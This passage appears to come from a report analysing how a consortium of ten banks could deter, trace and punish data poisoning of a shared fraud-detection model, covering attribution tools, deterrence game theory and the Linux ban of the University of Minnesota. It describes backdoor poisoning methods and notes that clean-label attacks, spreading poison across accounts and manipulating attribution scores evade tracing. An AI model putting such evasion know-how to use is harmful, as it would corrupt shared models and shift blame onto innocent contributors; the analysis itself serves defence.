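Their main application is certified models. For example, a regulator examines a program that recommends diets, and the provider commits to that program. Users can then check that the provider still runs the approved version. This works because the regulator examined the program before the provider committed to it, whereas the members of a confidential consortium have agreed not to examine one another's records. If Bank C commits to poisoned records and then trains on them, it passes every check, because a cryptographic commitment proves which records Bank C supplied but not why it supplied them.

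The commitment is still worth having. Once Bank C has sealed its data, it can't answer an accusation by producing a clean dataset and claiming to have used that one. The other banks also can't forge incriminating records and attribute them to Bank C. The banks first have to find the poisoned records among ten million, but if they do, the commitment makes those records evidence that an outsider can check.

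### Tracing a bad prediction to a contributor

CalTrain, the prototype from 2018, was an early attempt to do this. After training, a second TEE passes every record through the finished model and stores the record's label, contributor, hash and fingerprint. The fingerprint is the set of numbers the record produces in the neural network's second-to-last layer, which represents the features the model uses to make its decision.

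Suppose Bank H loses money on a payment with the odd reference. It runs the payment through the model and searches for the training records labelled "legitimate" whose fingerprints are closest to the payment's. If most of those records came from Bank C, the consortium asks Bank C for the originals and checks them against the stored hashes.

Gu and colleagues tried this on a face-recognition model that other researchers had backdoored so that it identified any face with a certain stamp as one actor. For a stamped picture of the director Ridley Scott, the nine closest training images were all poisoned. Gu and colleagues discuss three such searches in detail but give no overall error rate.

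#### If a member refuses to hand over its data

CalTrain relies on members to supply the original records when the consortium asks. Bank C might well refuse, or say it has deleted them, as privacy law sometimes requires. The other banks would then have a fingerprint, which they can't turn back into a payment, and a hash, which they can use only to check a record that someone else produces. They would know Bank C had supplied something resembling the payment the model misclassified, but they couldn't show anyone what it was.

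The contract could treat a refusal as misconduct. The penalty for refusing would have to be at least as large as the penalty for poisoning, or every guilty bank would refuse. An honest bank that had lost its records would then face the same penalty. Aumann and Lindell considered a similar excuse, that a party's computer crashed halfway through a protocol. They argue that an honest party can save its work to disk as it goes, so an unrecoverable crash at the critical moment would be highly suspicious. A consortium could likewise require members to keep their sealed data for a fixed number of years.

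Asharov and Orlandi's method of collecting the evidence before the suspect knows it is under suspicion would be safer still. The training server already receives every record encrypted, so the consortium could keep those copies and let an agreed program inside a TEE decrypt only the suspicious ones. But this would create a long-lived store of all ten banks' payments, which some banks might refuse to allow.

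#### Scoring contributors without their help

*UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024; revised September 2025) describes a tool that needs no help from the suspect. The tool is designed for models trained with secure multiparty computation, though its scoring method doesn't depend on that.

During training, each record pushes the model's parameters in a certain direction, called its gradient. UTrace stores compressed gradients at several checkpoints. When somebody reports a wrong prediction, the tool computes the gradient for that prediction and measures how well each training record's gradient lines up with it:

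score of a record = sum over checkpoints of (learning rate × cosine of the angle between the two gradients).

The learning rate is the size of the training step at that checkpoint. The cosine is 1 if the record pushed the model straight towards the wrong prediction and 0 if it pushed in an unrelated direction. A contributor's score is the average of its highest-scoring records, typically the top 32 in the image tests. Averaging all its records would hide the effect of Bank C's few hundred bad payments among a million good ones. UTrace reveals only the contributors' scores, so the records stay private.

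Rose and colleagues tested ten attacks on four datasets: two of small images, one of computer programs that might be malware, and one of film reviews. In most tests, ten owners supplied the data, and one to four of them were malicious. They set the accusation threshold so that ordinary errors by clean models would produce false positives only 0.1% of the time. The table shows the results for one of the image datasets.

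| Attack | Malicious owners identified when there was one | Malicious owners identified when there were four | Highest false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets: visible trigger, false labels | 99.8% | 95.5% | 0.02% |
| Subpopulation: false labels for one kind of image | 72.2% | 24.0% | 0% |
| Witches' Brew: subtle changes, correct labels, chosen target images | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sleeper Agent: subtle changes, correct labels, hidden trigger | 35.3% | 0.2% | 0.10% |

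Bank C's scheme, with its visible trigger and false labels, most resembles BadNets, which UTrace traces almost perfectly. UTrace also identified 98.4% of the culprits in one backdoor attack on the malware data and 81% in one on the film reviews. But a careful poisoner can choose from the attacks that are hardest to trace, which leave the labels correct. Spreading the poison over several accounts also makes it harder to trace.

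An earlier tool, Camel, approximately removes one contributor's data from the model at a time and checks whether the error disappears. With a single culprit, this approach beat UTrace on Subpopulation (92.1%) and Sleeper Agent (79.4%). It works poorly when two contributors hold the same poison, because removing one copy leaves the other. When Rose and colleagues designed an attack specifically against it, the approach identified a lone culprit less than 1% of the time, compared with 99.8% for UTrace.

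#### How often the tools accuse the innocent

Rose and colleagues warn that false accusations can have legal consequences for innocent data owners. They therefore fixed a low false positive rate first, then tried to catch as many culprits as possible.

Whether 0.1% is low enough depends on how many errors the consortium investigates. Suppose the banks trace 1,000 missed frauds, of which the backdoor caused only one. If each honest bank has a 0.1% chance of being wrongly identified in each investigation, the traces will point to honest banks about ten times and to Bank C about once. If the backdoor caused 50 of the missed frauds, the traces will point to Bank C about 50 times, while the false traces will probably be scattered among the other banks. A consortium should therefore wait for a pattern before it accuses anyone, although the backdoor will keep costing its members money while they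 wait.

Patterns can mislead when members hold different kinds of data. The owners in the UTrace experiments held almost the same mix of data, whereas Bank J serves mainly farmers. Its records are probably the closest match to any farmer's payment, so tracing could repeatedly point to Bank J when the model misjudges these payments, even if the bank has done nothing wrong. Rose and colleagues also assume that whoever reports an error is honest. They acknowledge that a dishonest client could choose which errors to submit to incriminate a particular owner, and they suggest adding cryptographic safeguards.

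An attested program in a TEE could sign the result of a trace, so a judge could be sure nobody had tampered with the calculation. The result would still be a similarity score, and the judge would have to decide how much similarity amounts to guilt.

#### Work from 2026

Newer tools haven't closed this gap. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) describes a tool that traces a backdoored suggestion from a code-writing model to the training examples behind it. In one set of tests, the tool wrongly flagged between 28 and 69 of 80,000 clean examples, or less than 0.1%. Payments may behave differently from code, but at the same rate, ten million payments would produce 3,500 to 8,600 false flags. Each bank would have several hundred, about as many as Bank C has poisoned records, so a tool that is good at finding bad records can still be poor at identifying the member responsible.

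According to *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026), a participant can also manipulate its own contribution score without making the model less accurate, so a consortium that relies on these scores may blame the wrong member.

*PoCQ* (2026) comes closer to an accusation that others can check. It is a design for federated learning without a central server, in which participants assess each other's model updates and publish every decision as evidence that the rest can recompute or challenge. The group permanently expels a participant only if the shared ledger clearly shows that it broke the rules, which is misconduct that cryptography can prove. If a participant's data are merely unusual, the group suspends it temporarily.

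### From an account to an intention

Suppose the banks trace several hundred false records to Bank C's account, and the hashes match. Bank C may still have been careless or hacked rather than dishonest.

Careless labelling can be common. When Gu and colleagues checked the actor's 1,000 training images in the original dataset, which nobody had poisoned, they found that 24.3% were plainly mislabelled. Only 49.7% were correct, and the rest were no longer available. In one of their searches, three of these mislabelled images appeared among the nine closest matches, alongside the poisoned images. A trace can therefore lead to both careless and malicious contributors, and both may have helped cause the error.

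The pattern of false records helps distinguish poisoning from carelessness. Random carelessness wouldn't single out payments that share the same wording, but a faulty rule in the bank's software might, for instance by marking every payment to certain merchants as legitimate. Checking whether the payments took place would reveal more. A payment between banks appears in both banks' records, and a careless bank mislabels real payments rather than inventing hundreds of new ones.

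Even finding invented payments doesn't establish who invented them. Bank C holds the access logs and emails that could show whether management made the decision, an employee acted alone, or an intruder hijacked the account, and it will favour whichever explanation harms it least. Someone else may also have arranged the evidence to implicate Bank C.

*Rational Protocol Design* (Garay, Katz and colleagues, 2013) models the attacker as an outsider who pays for each participant it corrupts, and models the fear of getting caught as a loss to that attacker. In a consortium, the loss may fall on somebody else. A criminal who bribes a clerk at Bank D with 50,000 euros loses nothing when the other banks fine Bank D. The fine deters the criminal only indirectly, if it makes Bank D supervise its staff better, which raises the price of corrupting them.

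The consortium could stop asking about intention and hold each member liable for whatever arrives through its account. In the earlier arithmetic, this would remove the step with a 0.8 chance of success and raise the chance of punishing a poisoner from 0.30 to 0.38. But careless and hacked members would pay the same penalty as poisoners, which could keep honest banks away. The consortium could avoid some of this by charging a modest sum for false records traced to a member's account and keeping the full penalty for cases where it can show that someone in charge at the bank knew the records were false.

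## Why better attribution can weaken deterrence when there are several suspects

A better tracing tool raises the chance of punishing a poisoner (q1), lowers the chance of punishing an honest member (q0), or does both. But a bank's risk of punishment also depends on how suspicious the other banks look. If everybody already distrusts Bank C, Bank E can poison the data and expect Bank C to get the blame.

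Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020) modeled this problem mathematically in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*. They focused on cyberattacks between states but noted that pollution and crime raise similar difficulties. They found that some improvements in attribution always help deter attacks, while others can increase them.

### Several suspects and a cautious punisher

The model has several possible attackers and one defender. In a consortium, the attackers are banks that might poison the data, and the defender is the rest of the consortium, acting as a single decision-maker.

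In each training round, at most one bank, chosen at random, has an opportunity to poison the data and decides whether to take it. The consortium sees only a signal, which stands for all the evidence it has, such as a run of missed frauds or the result of a trace. It then decides which banks to punish, if any.

The evidence can mislead the consortium in three ways. It can suggest poisoning when there was none (a false alarm), fail to reveal real poisoning (a detection failure), or point to the wrong culprit (misidentification). In 1998, for example, American investigators blamed Iraq for attacks on military computers that were actually carried out by three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

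A bank with an opportunity compares its gain with the extra risk of punishment. If x is the gain divided by the penalty, the bank poisons the data when

x > sum over signals of (a − h) × r.

Here a is the chance of the signal if the bank poisons the data, h is the chance of the signal if nobody does, and r is the chance that the consortium punishes the bank after seeing the signal. The right-hand side is how much poisoning raises the bank's chance of punishment. It equals q1 − q0, so this is Png's inequality again. By Lando's argument, the risk of being blamed for another bank's poison doesn't count.

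The consortium wants to punish only the guilty. Punishing a guilty bank brings it a benefit of y, and punishing an innocent one brings y − 1, so the cost of a mistake serves as the unit of measurement. If β is the probability that a bank is guilty, punishing it pays on average when

y > 1 − β.

The benefit, y, must exceed the probability that the bank is innocent, so a consortium with a y of 1/4 has to be more than 75% sure that the bank is guilty.

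The consortium works out β with Bayes' rule:

β = (chance that this bank poisoned the data and produced this evidence) / (chance of this evidence from any cause).

The denominator includes poisoning by the other banks. That is how one bank's behaviour changes another bank's risk.

### How one suspect shelters the others

Suppose a piece of evidence is equally likely whether Bank C or Bank E poisoned the data, and false alarms never happen. If each bank poisons the data in 10% of rounds, the evidence makes each 50% likely to be guilty. If Bank C then becomes more aggressive and poisons it in 30% of rounds, the same evidence makes Bank C 75% likely to be guilty and Bank E only 25%.

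The consortium now has less reason to punish Bank E, even though neither Bank E nor the tracing tool has changed. Smaller gains are therefore enough to make poisoning the data worthwhile for Bank E. When it does poison the data, it takes some of the suspicion off Bank C. Baliga and colleagues prove that if one attacker becomes more aggressive, the others attack at least as often as before, and generally more. In Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018), Baliga gives an example: if America tends to blame Russia, China or even France could hack America with little fear of reprisals.

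The process doesn't escalate without limit, because suspicion depends on how the banks compare with one another. If every bank doubled its rate of poisoning, each would look at least as guilty as before, so none would be better protected from blame. The model therefore has only one equilibrium, meaning one set of strategies that nobody wants to change. Theories of crime waves often have several, because more crime leaves the police with fewer resources for each case, which makes further crime safer.

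So the consortium also can't safely focus on its worst member alone. If it blamed Bank C for everything, the other banks could poison the data without being punished.

### A tool that finds more poison but blurs the blame

Baliga and colleagues give a numerical example in which Iran faces attacks from Israel and Saudi Arabia. The example is easy to adapt to a consortium in which only Banks C and E might misbehave.

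In each round, Bank E has an opportunity to poison the data, Bank C has one, or neither does, and the three cases are equally likely. The penalty is 8 million euros. Bank E would gain 8 million with probability 4/5 and 4 million otherwise. Bank C would gain 8 million or 2 million, with equal probability. Each bank knows its own gain before it decides, but the consortium knows only the odds. The consortium punishes a bank when it is more than 75% sure that the bank is guilty.

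The consortium replaces its tracing tool with a new one that detects everything Bank E does.

| What happened | Trace finds nothing | Trace points to Bank E | Trace points to Bank C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody poisoned the data | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bank E did, old tool | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Bank E did, new tool | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Bank C did, either tool | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

With the old tool, each bank poisons the data only when it stands to gain 8 million, so Bank E takes 4/5 of its opportunities and Bank C takes 1/2. When a trace points to Bank E, the probability that Bank E is guilty is

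(4/5 × 2/3) / (4/5 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/3) = 16/21, or about 0.76.

This is just enough for the consortium to punish it. A trace that points to Bank C is conclusive, because Bank E's poison never looks like Bank C's. Poisoning therefore raises Bank E's chance of punishment by 2/3. With a penalty of 8 million, the expected cost is 5.3 million, which deters Bank E from poisoning for the smaller gain but not for the larger. Poisoning raises Bank C's chance of punishment by 1/3, an expected cost of 2.7 million, which also deters it only from poisoning for the smaller gain.

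With the new tool, a trace that points to Bank C could also be the work of Bank E. If both banks went on behaving as before, the probability that Bank C is guilty would be

(1/2 × 1/3) / (1/2 × 1/3 + 4/5 × 1/3) = 5/13, or about 0.38.

Bank E would be the culprit with probability 0.62. Neither figure reaches 0.75, so the consortium punishes nobody. Bank C now has nothing to fear and poisons the data even for 2 million. This weakens the evidence against Bank E as well. When a trace points to Bank E, the probability that it is guilty falls to

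(4/5 × 2/3) / (4/5 × 2/3 + 1 × 1/3) = 8/13, or about 0.62.

The consortium stops punishing Bank E too, and both banks end up taking every opportunity to poison the data, where before they did so with probabilities 4/5 and 1/2. The share of rounds with poisoned data rises from 43% to 67%, even though the new tool misses less.

The collapse is total partly because the old tool's 0.76 was barely above the threshold of 0.75. If the consortium were willing to act when 60% sure, Bank C would still take every opportunity under the new tool, but Bank E would remain at 4/5.

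### A clue that reassures by its absence

Deterrence can also suffer when there is only one suspect and the new evidence is better in every respect. Baliga and colleagues imagine that American investigators discover a snippet of code that only North Korean hackers use. If an attack later comes from a North Korean server without the snippet, the investigators are less inclined to blame North Korea than before the discovery.

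In the consortium's version, Bank C can poison the data in every round. It gains 2 million euros if it does, and the penalty is 6 million. An alarm goes off with probability 3/4 if Bank C has poisoned the data and 1/4 if it hasn't. The consortium punishes Bank C only if an alarm has gone off and, given the alarm, Bank C is at least 50% likely to be guilty.

Bank C can't settle into total honesty. If it never poisoned the data, every alarm would be false, the consortium would ignore them all, and poisoning would pay. Nor can it poison the data every time, because the consortium would then act on every alarm. The two sides settle where the consortium is exactly undecided after an alarm. If p is the probability that Bank C poisons the data, this means

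β = (3/4 × p) / (3/4 × p + 1/4 × (1 − p)) = 1/2, which gives p = 1/4.

The consortium punishes after two-thirds of alarms. Poisoning then raises Bank C's risk of punishment by (3/4 − 1/4) × 2/3 = 1/3. With a penalty of 6 million, this raises its expected penalty by 2 million, which equals its gain from poisoning.

Now the consortium learns to recognise a trace left by the software with which Bank C invents payments. Honest data never contain it. If Bank C poisons the data, the consortium finds the trace with probability 1/4, gets an ordinary alarm with probability 1/2, and sees nothing with probability 1/4. False alarms are as common as before. If Bank C kept p at 1/4, an ordinary alarm would now imply guilt with a probability of only

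(1/2 × 1/4) / (1/2 × 1/4 + 1/4 × 3/4) = 0.4.

The consortium would therefore stop acting on ordinary alarms. The conclusive clue alone can't deter Bank C, since a 1/4 chance of losing 6 million costs it 1.5 million on average. Bank C poisons the data more often until an ordinary alarm again leaves the consortium undecided about whether to act, which happens at p = 1/3.

In a round where Bank C leaves the data alone, the clue cuts its chance of wrongful punishment from 1/6 to 1/12. But the clue makes the consortium as a whole worse off if one backdoor does more than half as much damage as one wrongful punishment.

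Both examples depend on the banks knowing how the consortium gathers evidence. A secret improvement can't backfire in this way, because poisoners won't react to it. Governments may be able to keep such secrets, but a consortium that runs its tracing program in a TEE would normally let every member examine the code. This makes its accusations credible, but it also lets a poisoner learn which evidence to avoid leaving.

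### Which improvements are safe

Baliga and colleagues sort improvements by their effect on the equilibrium.

| Change in the evidence | Can poisoning increase? |
|---|---|
| Fewer false alarms | No |
| More detection, with no change in how reliably an alarm names the culprit | No |
| More detection, with the newly detected culprits always named correctly | No |
| Missing some poison instead of tracing it to the wrong bank | No |
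| More detection, with the newly detected culprits hard to identify | Yes |
| More certainty about evidence that already leads to punishment | Yes |

Fewer false alarms strengthen deterrence because each alarm becomes more convincing and staying honest gives a bank better protection from punishment. Better detection has a similar effect when it leaves identification unchanged, because suspicion depends on the ratio of real detections to false alarms. The fourth row reverses the first numerical example. A consortium that went back to the old tool would miss a third of Bank E's poison but could again punish Bank C with confidence.

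The banks can test a new tool before they adopt it. Holding everyone's behaviour fixed, they work out how much poisoning would raise each member's chance of punishment with the old tool and the new one. If the figure doesn't fall for any member, poisoning can't become more common. The new tool in the first example fails because Bank C's figure drops from 1/3 to zero, and the conclusive clue fails because the figure drops from 1/3 to 1/4. The average over all members could rise even if one member's figure fell, so a developer who reports only how many culprits a tool catches hasn't shown that it will deter anyone.

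Adding a milder penalty can also weaken deterrence, because the other banks might settle for it (the modest charge for false records, for instance) in cases where they would otherwise have imposed the full penalty. They could limit this temptation by agreeing beforehand which evidence leads to which penalty. Adding a harsher penalty to the existing options never weakens deterrence in the model, because the consortium can still use the old penalty when it has doubts.

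### Who gets framed

A false flag is an attack arranged so that someone else appears responsible. According to American officials, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. North Korea was already a plausible suspect because it had hacked Sony Pictures.

Baliga and colleagues extend their model to let one attacker imitate the others. Other things being equal, the attacker prefers to imitate a party that attacks often, that is easy to copy, or whose own attacks are easy to detect and identify. When this last kind of party is guilty, the evidence nearly always points to it, so evidence pointing to it looks especially damning and draws suspicion away from the imitator.

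In a consortium, the most likely victims are therefore members with a bad reputation or very recognisable data, such as Bank J, which serves farmers. Bank C couldn't submit records in Bank J's name without stealing Bank J's key, but it could put its own trigger in payments that looked like those of farmers. A trace might then return many of Bank J's honest records along with the poisoned ones.

Imitation is probably getting easier. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) had AI agents imitate five well-known hacking groups. In the ten experiments on a simulated company network, 55% to 80% of the techniques the agents used appeared in the official profile of the group they were imitating. The researchers, some of whom work for a security company, think investigators could plausibly mistake the agents for the real groups. But matching a published profile is easier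 than fooling an investigator who has other evidence.

### Promising to punish

In the examples so far, the consortium decides whether to punish after it has seen the evidence. By then the poison is already in the model, and the consortium asks only whether the suspect is probably guilty. It ignores the effect that a firm policy would have had on the suspect's decision. Commitment corrects this by binding the consortium in advance to punish even when it would later prefer not to. (It has nothing to do with the cryptographic commitments that seal a member's data.)

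Baliga and colleagues prove that if the defender can commit to its best policy, no attacker attacks more often than before. The defender punishes each attacker at least as readily as before after some kinds of evidence, but may become more lenient after others.

Their example has a single suspect. Suppose Bank C can poison the data in half of all rounds. It gains either 2 million or 8 million euros from doing so, with equal probability, and the penalty is 8 million. The consortium's benefit from punishing also varies, so without a commitment it sometimes punishes when it is 40% sure of Bank C's guilt and sometimes only when it is 80% sure.

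| Evidence | Chance if Bank C poisoned the data | Chance if it didn't | Chance of punishment without commitment | Chance of punishment with commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/6 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Ambiguous | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Strong | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 3/4 |

Ambiguous evidence is equally likely whether Bank C is guilty or not, so acting on it raises the risk of punishment equally for honesty and for poisoning. Only strong evidence deters poisoning. Without a commitment, strong evidence makes punishment more likely if Bank C poisons by only (1/2 − 1/6) × 1/2 = 1/6. That is an expected cost of 1.3 million, which is too little to deter Bank C, so it poisons at every opportunity. Poisoning is then so common that the consortium is 50% sure of Bank C's guilt even when the evidence is ambiguous, and half the time that is enough for it to punish.

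With a commitment, the consortium ignores ambiguous evidence and punishes more often when the evidence is strong. Bank C's extra risk rises to (1/2 − 1/6) × 3/4 = 1/4. The expected cost of 2 million is just enough to deter it from the smaller gain, and poisoning falls from half of all rounds to a quarter. The chance that a guilty Bank C pays the penalty falls slightly, from 42% to 38%, but the risk for an honest Bank C halves, from 25% to 12.5%. The wider gap between these two risks deters Bank C from poisoning.

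The extra threat also works best on attackers who are easy to identify, or whose gains from an attack are close to the point where they would change their minds, and Baliga and colleagues direct it at them. A bank that would poison the data regardless of the threat is a poor target, however dangerous it is.

The ten banks could commit to the penalty by contract, or have a program inside the TEE impose it automatically. But a program can't judge intention, and the more the penalty depends on intention, the more room the banks have to change their minds later.

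### Claims of strength that nobody can check

Announcing that punishment will be severe is easier than making a binding commitment. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2022), in *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling*, studied whether such announcements work when the attacker can't verify them. In their model, the defender is strong or weak depending on how much its punishment would hurt, and it can freely claim to be either. In a consortium, the unverifiable strength might be a regulator's private assurance that it will act on the consortium's findings.

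The announcements can't be completely honest, because if Bank C believed every claim of strength, a weak consortium would claim to be strong too. Partly honest announcements are possible, however, and can discourage attacks a little. In a numerical case from the working paper that preceded the article, *Deterrence and Cheap Talk* (2019), a strong defender always claims to be strong, a weak one does so about 44% of the time, and the probability of attack falls from 77.2% to 71.5%.

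Attacks in this case are more common after a claim of strength (87%) than after an admission of weakness (41%). A defender that has admitted weakness punishes only after an alarm, whereas one that has claimed strength punishes regardless of the evidence, so holding back does little to protect the attacker from punishment.

Welburn and colleagues also found a case in which announcements raise the probability of attack from 26.0% to 72.9% and still leave the defender slightly better off. The defender carries out fewer wrongful punishments, and more of the attacks come when it is strong and gains most from retaliating. This would rarely apply to a consortium, because the calculation assumes that a correct punishment recovers 70% to 90% of the damage, which a fine might do but an expulsion wouldn't.

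Policy writers tend to be more optimistic about announcements. The Stimson Center (2025), an American think tank, says cyber deterrence depends mainly on political resolve and recommends that states improve their signalling. The small gain in the working paper suggests that a consortium would do better to publish penalty rules that its members can check.

### How well this fits the ten banks

Baliga and colleagues illustrate their model with real cyberattacks, but these are anecdotes and don't show how often attackers hide behind one another. Experiments that test the model's central prediction are hard to find. How much a consortium should rely on that prediction therefore depends on how well the model's assumptions fit its situation.

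The model allows only one attack at a time. Baliga and colleagues say that it also covers simultaneous attacks if the evidence about each is independent and their costs add up. Neither condition can safely be assumed for a consortium's shared model, because two backdoors can interact and tracing tools have more trouble when several members are guilty.

The model also assumes that everyone knows the error rates and how tempted each bank is. The banks could measure a tool's error rates by planting harmless test records, though a real poisoner would try to be harder to trace than the tests. They have no comparable way to estimate how often members poison data, and β depends heavily on that estimate. In the clue example, after an ordinary alarm there is a 0.4 probability that Bank C is guilty if it poisons the data in a quarter of rounds, but only a 0.1 probability if it does so in one round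 in twenty. The numerical results are best read as a warning about what can go wrong, and the test for new tools is useful mainly for spotting members whose risk would fall.

The judges in a consortium are also the suspects. If Bank E poisoned the data, it can vote on whether to blame Bank C and has a strong incentive to do so. Baliga and colleagues suggest extending the model to players who can both attack and retaliate, but they haven't done so. Having an outside arbitrator decide whom to blame would bring the consortium closer to the model's single, disinterested defender.

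The assumption most likely to fail is that the defender gains from punishing the guilty. Baliga and colleagues justify it by pointing out that retaliation can interrupt an attack, build a reputation or satisfy a desire for revenge. But if the other nine banks expel Bank C, they also lose its million records. Suppose the model then saves each of them 3.6 million euros a year instead of 4 million. Each loses 0.4 million a year, or 3.6 million in total, and y may well be negative. If it is, the condition y > 1 − β fails even when the banks are certain that Bank C is guilty, so better attribution would not make the threat of expulsion believable.

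A fine has the opposite problem if the other banks keep the money. They would profit from punishing Bank C even if it were innocent, so they would have little reason to wait for good evidence. The model works only if the other banks are better off punishing a guilty bank and worse off punishing an innocent one, which depends on the penalty the consortium chooses.

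## Exclusion, lost reputation, deposits and damages as penalties

Expulsion is the easiest penalty for the other nine banks to impose on Bank C, since they need neither a court nor access to its money. They only have to stop training with it. How much this hurts Bank C depends on what membership is worth to it and how soon they expel it.

### How much expulsion deters

The joint model saves Bank C 4 million euros a year. If Bank C could instead save 3 million a year with a fraud model bought from a software company, membership would be worth only the 1 million a year it would lose by leaving. We call this yearly value v.

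Bank C also cares less about losses further in the future. With a discount factor d of 0.9, it treats a million euros next year like 900,000 euros today. If the consortium expels it L years after the poisoning, Bank C loses v in that year and in every later year. When it decides whether to poison the data, this loss is worth

v × (d^L + d^(L+1) + d^(L+2) + …) = d^L × v / (1 − d).

The consortium carries out the expulsion only with probability q, so the threat deters Bank C if its gain, b, satisfies

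b ≤ q × d^L × v / (1 − d).

With q at 0.30, expulsion after one year deters gains of up to 2.7 million, more than the merchants' fees of 2 million. Expulsion after four years deters gains of only up to 1.97 million, so Bank C goes ahead. These figures ignore the chance that the consortium expels an honest member by mistake. Counting it would weaken the threat, as it does with fines.

The value v also varies between members. A large bank with plenty of its own data usually gains least from a shared model and contributes most to it. The threat of expulsion is therefore weakest against the member whose data the others need most.

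### Consortia that end and models that members keep

The condition assumes that the consortium would otherwise go on forever. If it has an end, Bank C has fewer years of membership to lose.

| When the consortium ends | Largest gain that expulsion after one year deters, € million |
|---|---|
| Never | 2.7 |
| With a 20% chance each year | 0.77 |
| Two years after the year of the poisoning | 0.51 |
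| In the year of the poisoning | 0 |

Expulsion is no threat in the final year, when there is no later model to lose. If every bank expects the others to poison the last model, that model is worth little, so losing access to it is a weak threat the year before, and the same can happen in earlier years. Leaving the end date open avoids this, but even a 20% yearly chance of closure removes most of expulsion's deterrent effect.

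A bank that secretly plans to leave the consortium has little to lose from exclusion in its final year. The consortium could refuse data from any bank that has given notice, but a bank that means to poison the model is unlikely to give notice first.

Expulsion also takes away less if Bank C keeps the finished model, as every member does in CalTrain. Suppose its copy is worth 0.7 million in the first year after expulsion, 0.4 million in the second and 0.1 million in the third, as criminals change their methods. The largest gain that expulsion after one year deters then falls from 2.7 million to 2.4 million. The drop is small because Bank C still loses many later versions. If the consortium trains a single model and disbands, expulsion takes away nothing.

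The banks could instead keep the model inside a TEE and let members send it payments to score. They could then cut off Bank C the same day. But every member would depend on a service that the others could switch off, and a bank expelled by mistake would lose its fraud checks overnight.

### What expulsion costs the other banks

In the earlier example, expelling Bank C would cost it only 1 million a year, while losing its million records would cost the other nine members a combined 3.6 million a year. They may well let Bank C stay unless they have committed in advance to expelling it. A two-year suspension would cost them less than expulsion, but if it began a year after the poisoning, it would deter only gains of up to about 0.5 million.

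Other members may also leave. *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) models a consortium as a repeated game with audits and sanctions, in which members discount future payoffs as Bank C does. Participation in the model has tipping points at which a small change in the strength of sanctions can set off a chain of departures. The paper also derives a lower threshold for sanctions, below which members gain from harmful manipulation, and an upper one, above which sanctions also discourage useful cooperation. The tests used simulations and a set of clothing images, so they show that such chains are possible, not that real organisations behave this way.

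### A university banned from the Linux kernel

One well-documented case of excluding a whole institution comes from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Contributors propose changes to the code, called patches, and maintainers decide which to accept.

In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota tested whether Linux maintainers would notice deliberate bugs. They sent five patches from two accounts under false names. Three contained real bugs, and the maintainers accepted none of those three, according to Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*.

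The punishment came eight months later. *An update on the UMN affair* (Corbet, 2021) explains that another developer at the university had posted a faulty patch that came from an experimental code-analysis tool, and kernel developers suspected a new round of the experiment. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable versions, announced that he would ban all future contributions from the university and remove its earlier ones. Tom's Hardware pointed out that this affected all five of the university's campuses, although only two students had conducted the research.

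Corbet (2021) reported in *A statement on the UMN mess* that by 22 April 2021 the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board had found that the vast majority of the University of Minnesota's patches seemed to be in good faith. According to TechRadar's *Linux Foundation demands action from university found meddling with kernel*, the Foundation still required a full account of the buggy patches and the withdrawal of the research paper about them before the university's people could contribute again. The researchers apologised on 24 April and had withdrawn the paper by 29 April.

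Checking the university's earlier work took longer. HotHardware's *Linux Technical Advisory Board Issues Findings On UMN's Shady Kernel Conundrum* reports that the university had submitted nearly 400 bug fixes since 2018. Kroah-Hartman had proposed 190 removals but dropped most of them as reviewers found the patches to be valid. In its final report on 5 May, the board thanked 85 developers for helping with the review, according to a reader's comment on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021). None of the deliberately buggy code had reached the main kernel. The board recommended that the university review its patches internally before submitting them. Four days later, the university accepted the findings with one small correction.

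The ban put pressure on the university's managers, who can supervise their staff in a way that kernel maintainers can't. A university also has more to lose than two students do. The computer science department made its first public statement on 21 April, and the researchers gave in within days.

But the patch that triggered the ban was probably submitted in good faith, and the ban covered hundreds of people who had nothing to do with either project. A commenter on LWN's *A statement on the UMN mess* pointed out that removing everything from the university would not have caught patches sent under false names. When Pavel Machek (2021) questioned a notice that described the university's patches as submitted in bad faith, the board member Kees Cook agreed that it should have distinguished malicious changes from valid fixes. Another LWN commenter complained that one maintainer had imposed the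 ban on his own and left others with the extra work. A consortium could avoid that last problem by deciding beforehand who may expel a member and on what evidence.

The ten banks would also find such a mistake harder to repair. Kernel code is public, so 85 people could reread the suspicious patches and keep the good ones. The other nine banks can't read Bank C's records, so they would have to keep or discard all million of them unless their tracing tool works well.

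### Who hears about the finding

The Minnesota ban made headlines partly because it named a university. As one LWN commenter remarked, nobody would have reported a ban on an unknown individual. Bank C also has a reputation to lose, but the damage would depend on who learns what it did.

If only the other nine banks know, Bank C may lose business with them, such as loans between banks or places in later joint projects. Its customers, investors and supervisors can react only if somebody tells them. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) measured such reactions to announcements of penalties against British firms. The fall in a firm's share price was on average almost nine times as large as the financial penalty. The fall occurred only when the misconduct had harmed people who dealt with the firm, such as customers and investors. Bank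 C's victims are mainly other banks and their customers, so its own customers may not mind much.

A confidentiality clause could keep them from finding out. Members of a data consortium have good reason to promise secrecy about each other's affairs, and a broadly worded promise would cover the finding against Bank C. The other nine banks may also prefer silence, because their own customers would learn that the fraud model had a backdoor, and criminals might learn which wording to use before the banks had replaced the model. The threat of publicity is believable only if the contract exempts confirmed findings from the secrecy clause and names somebody, preferably an outsider, who must publish them.

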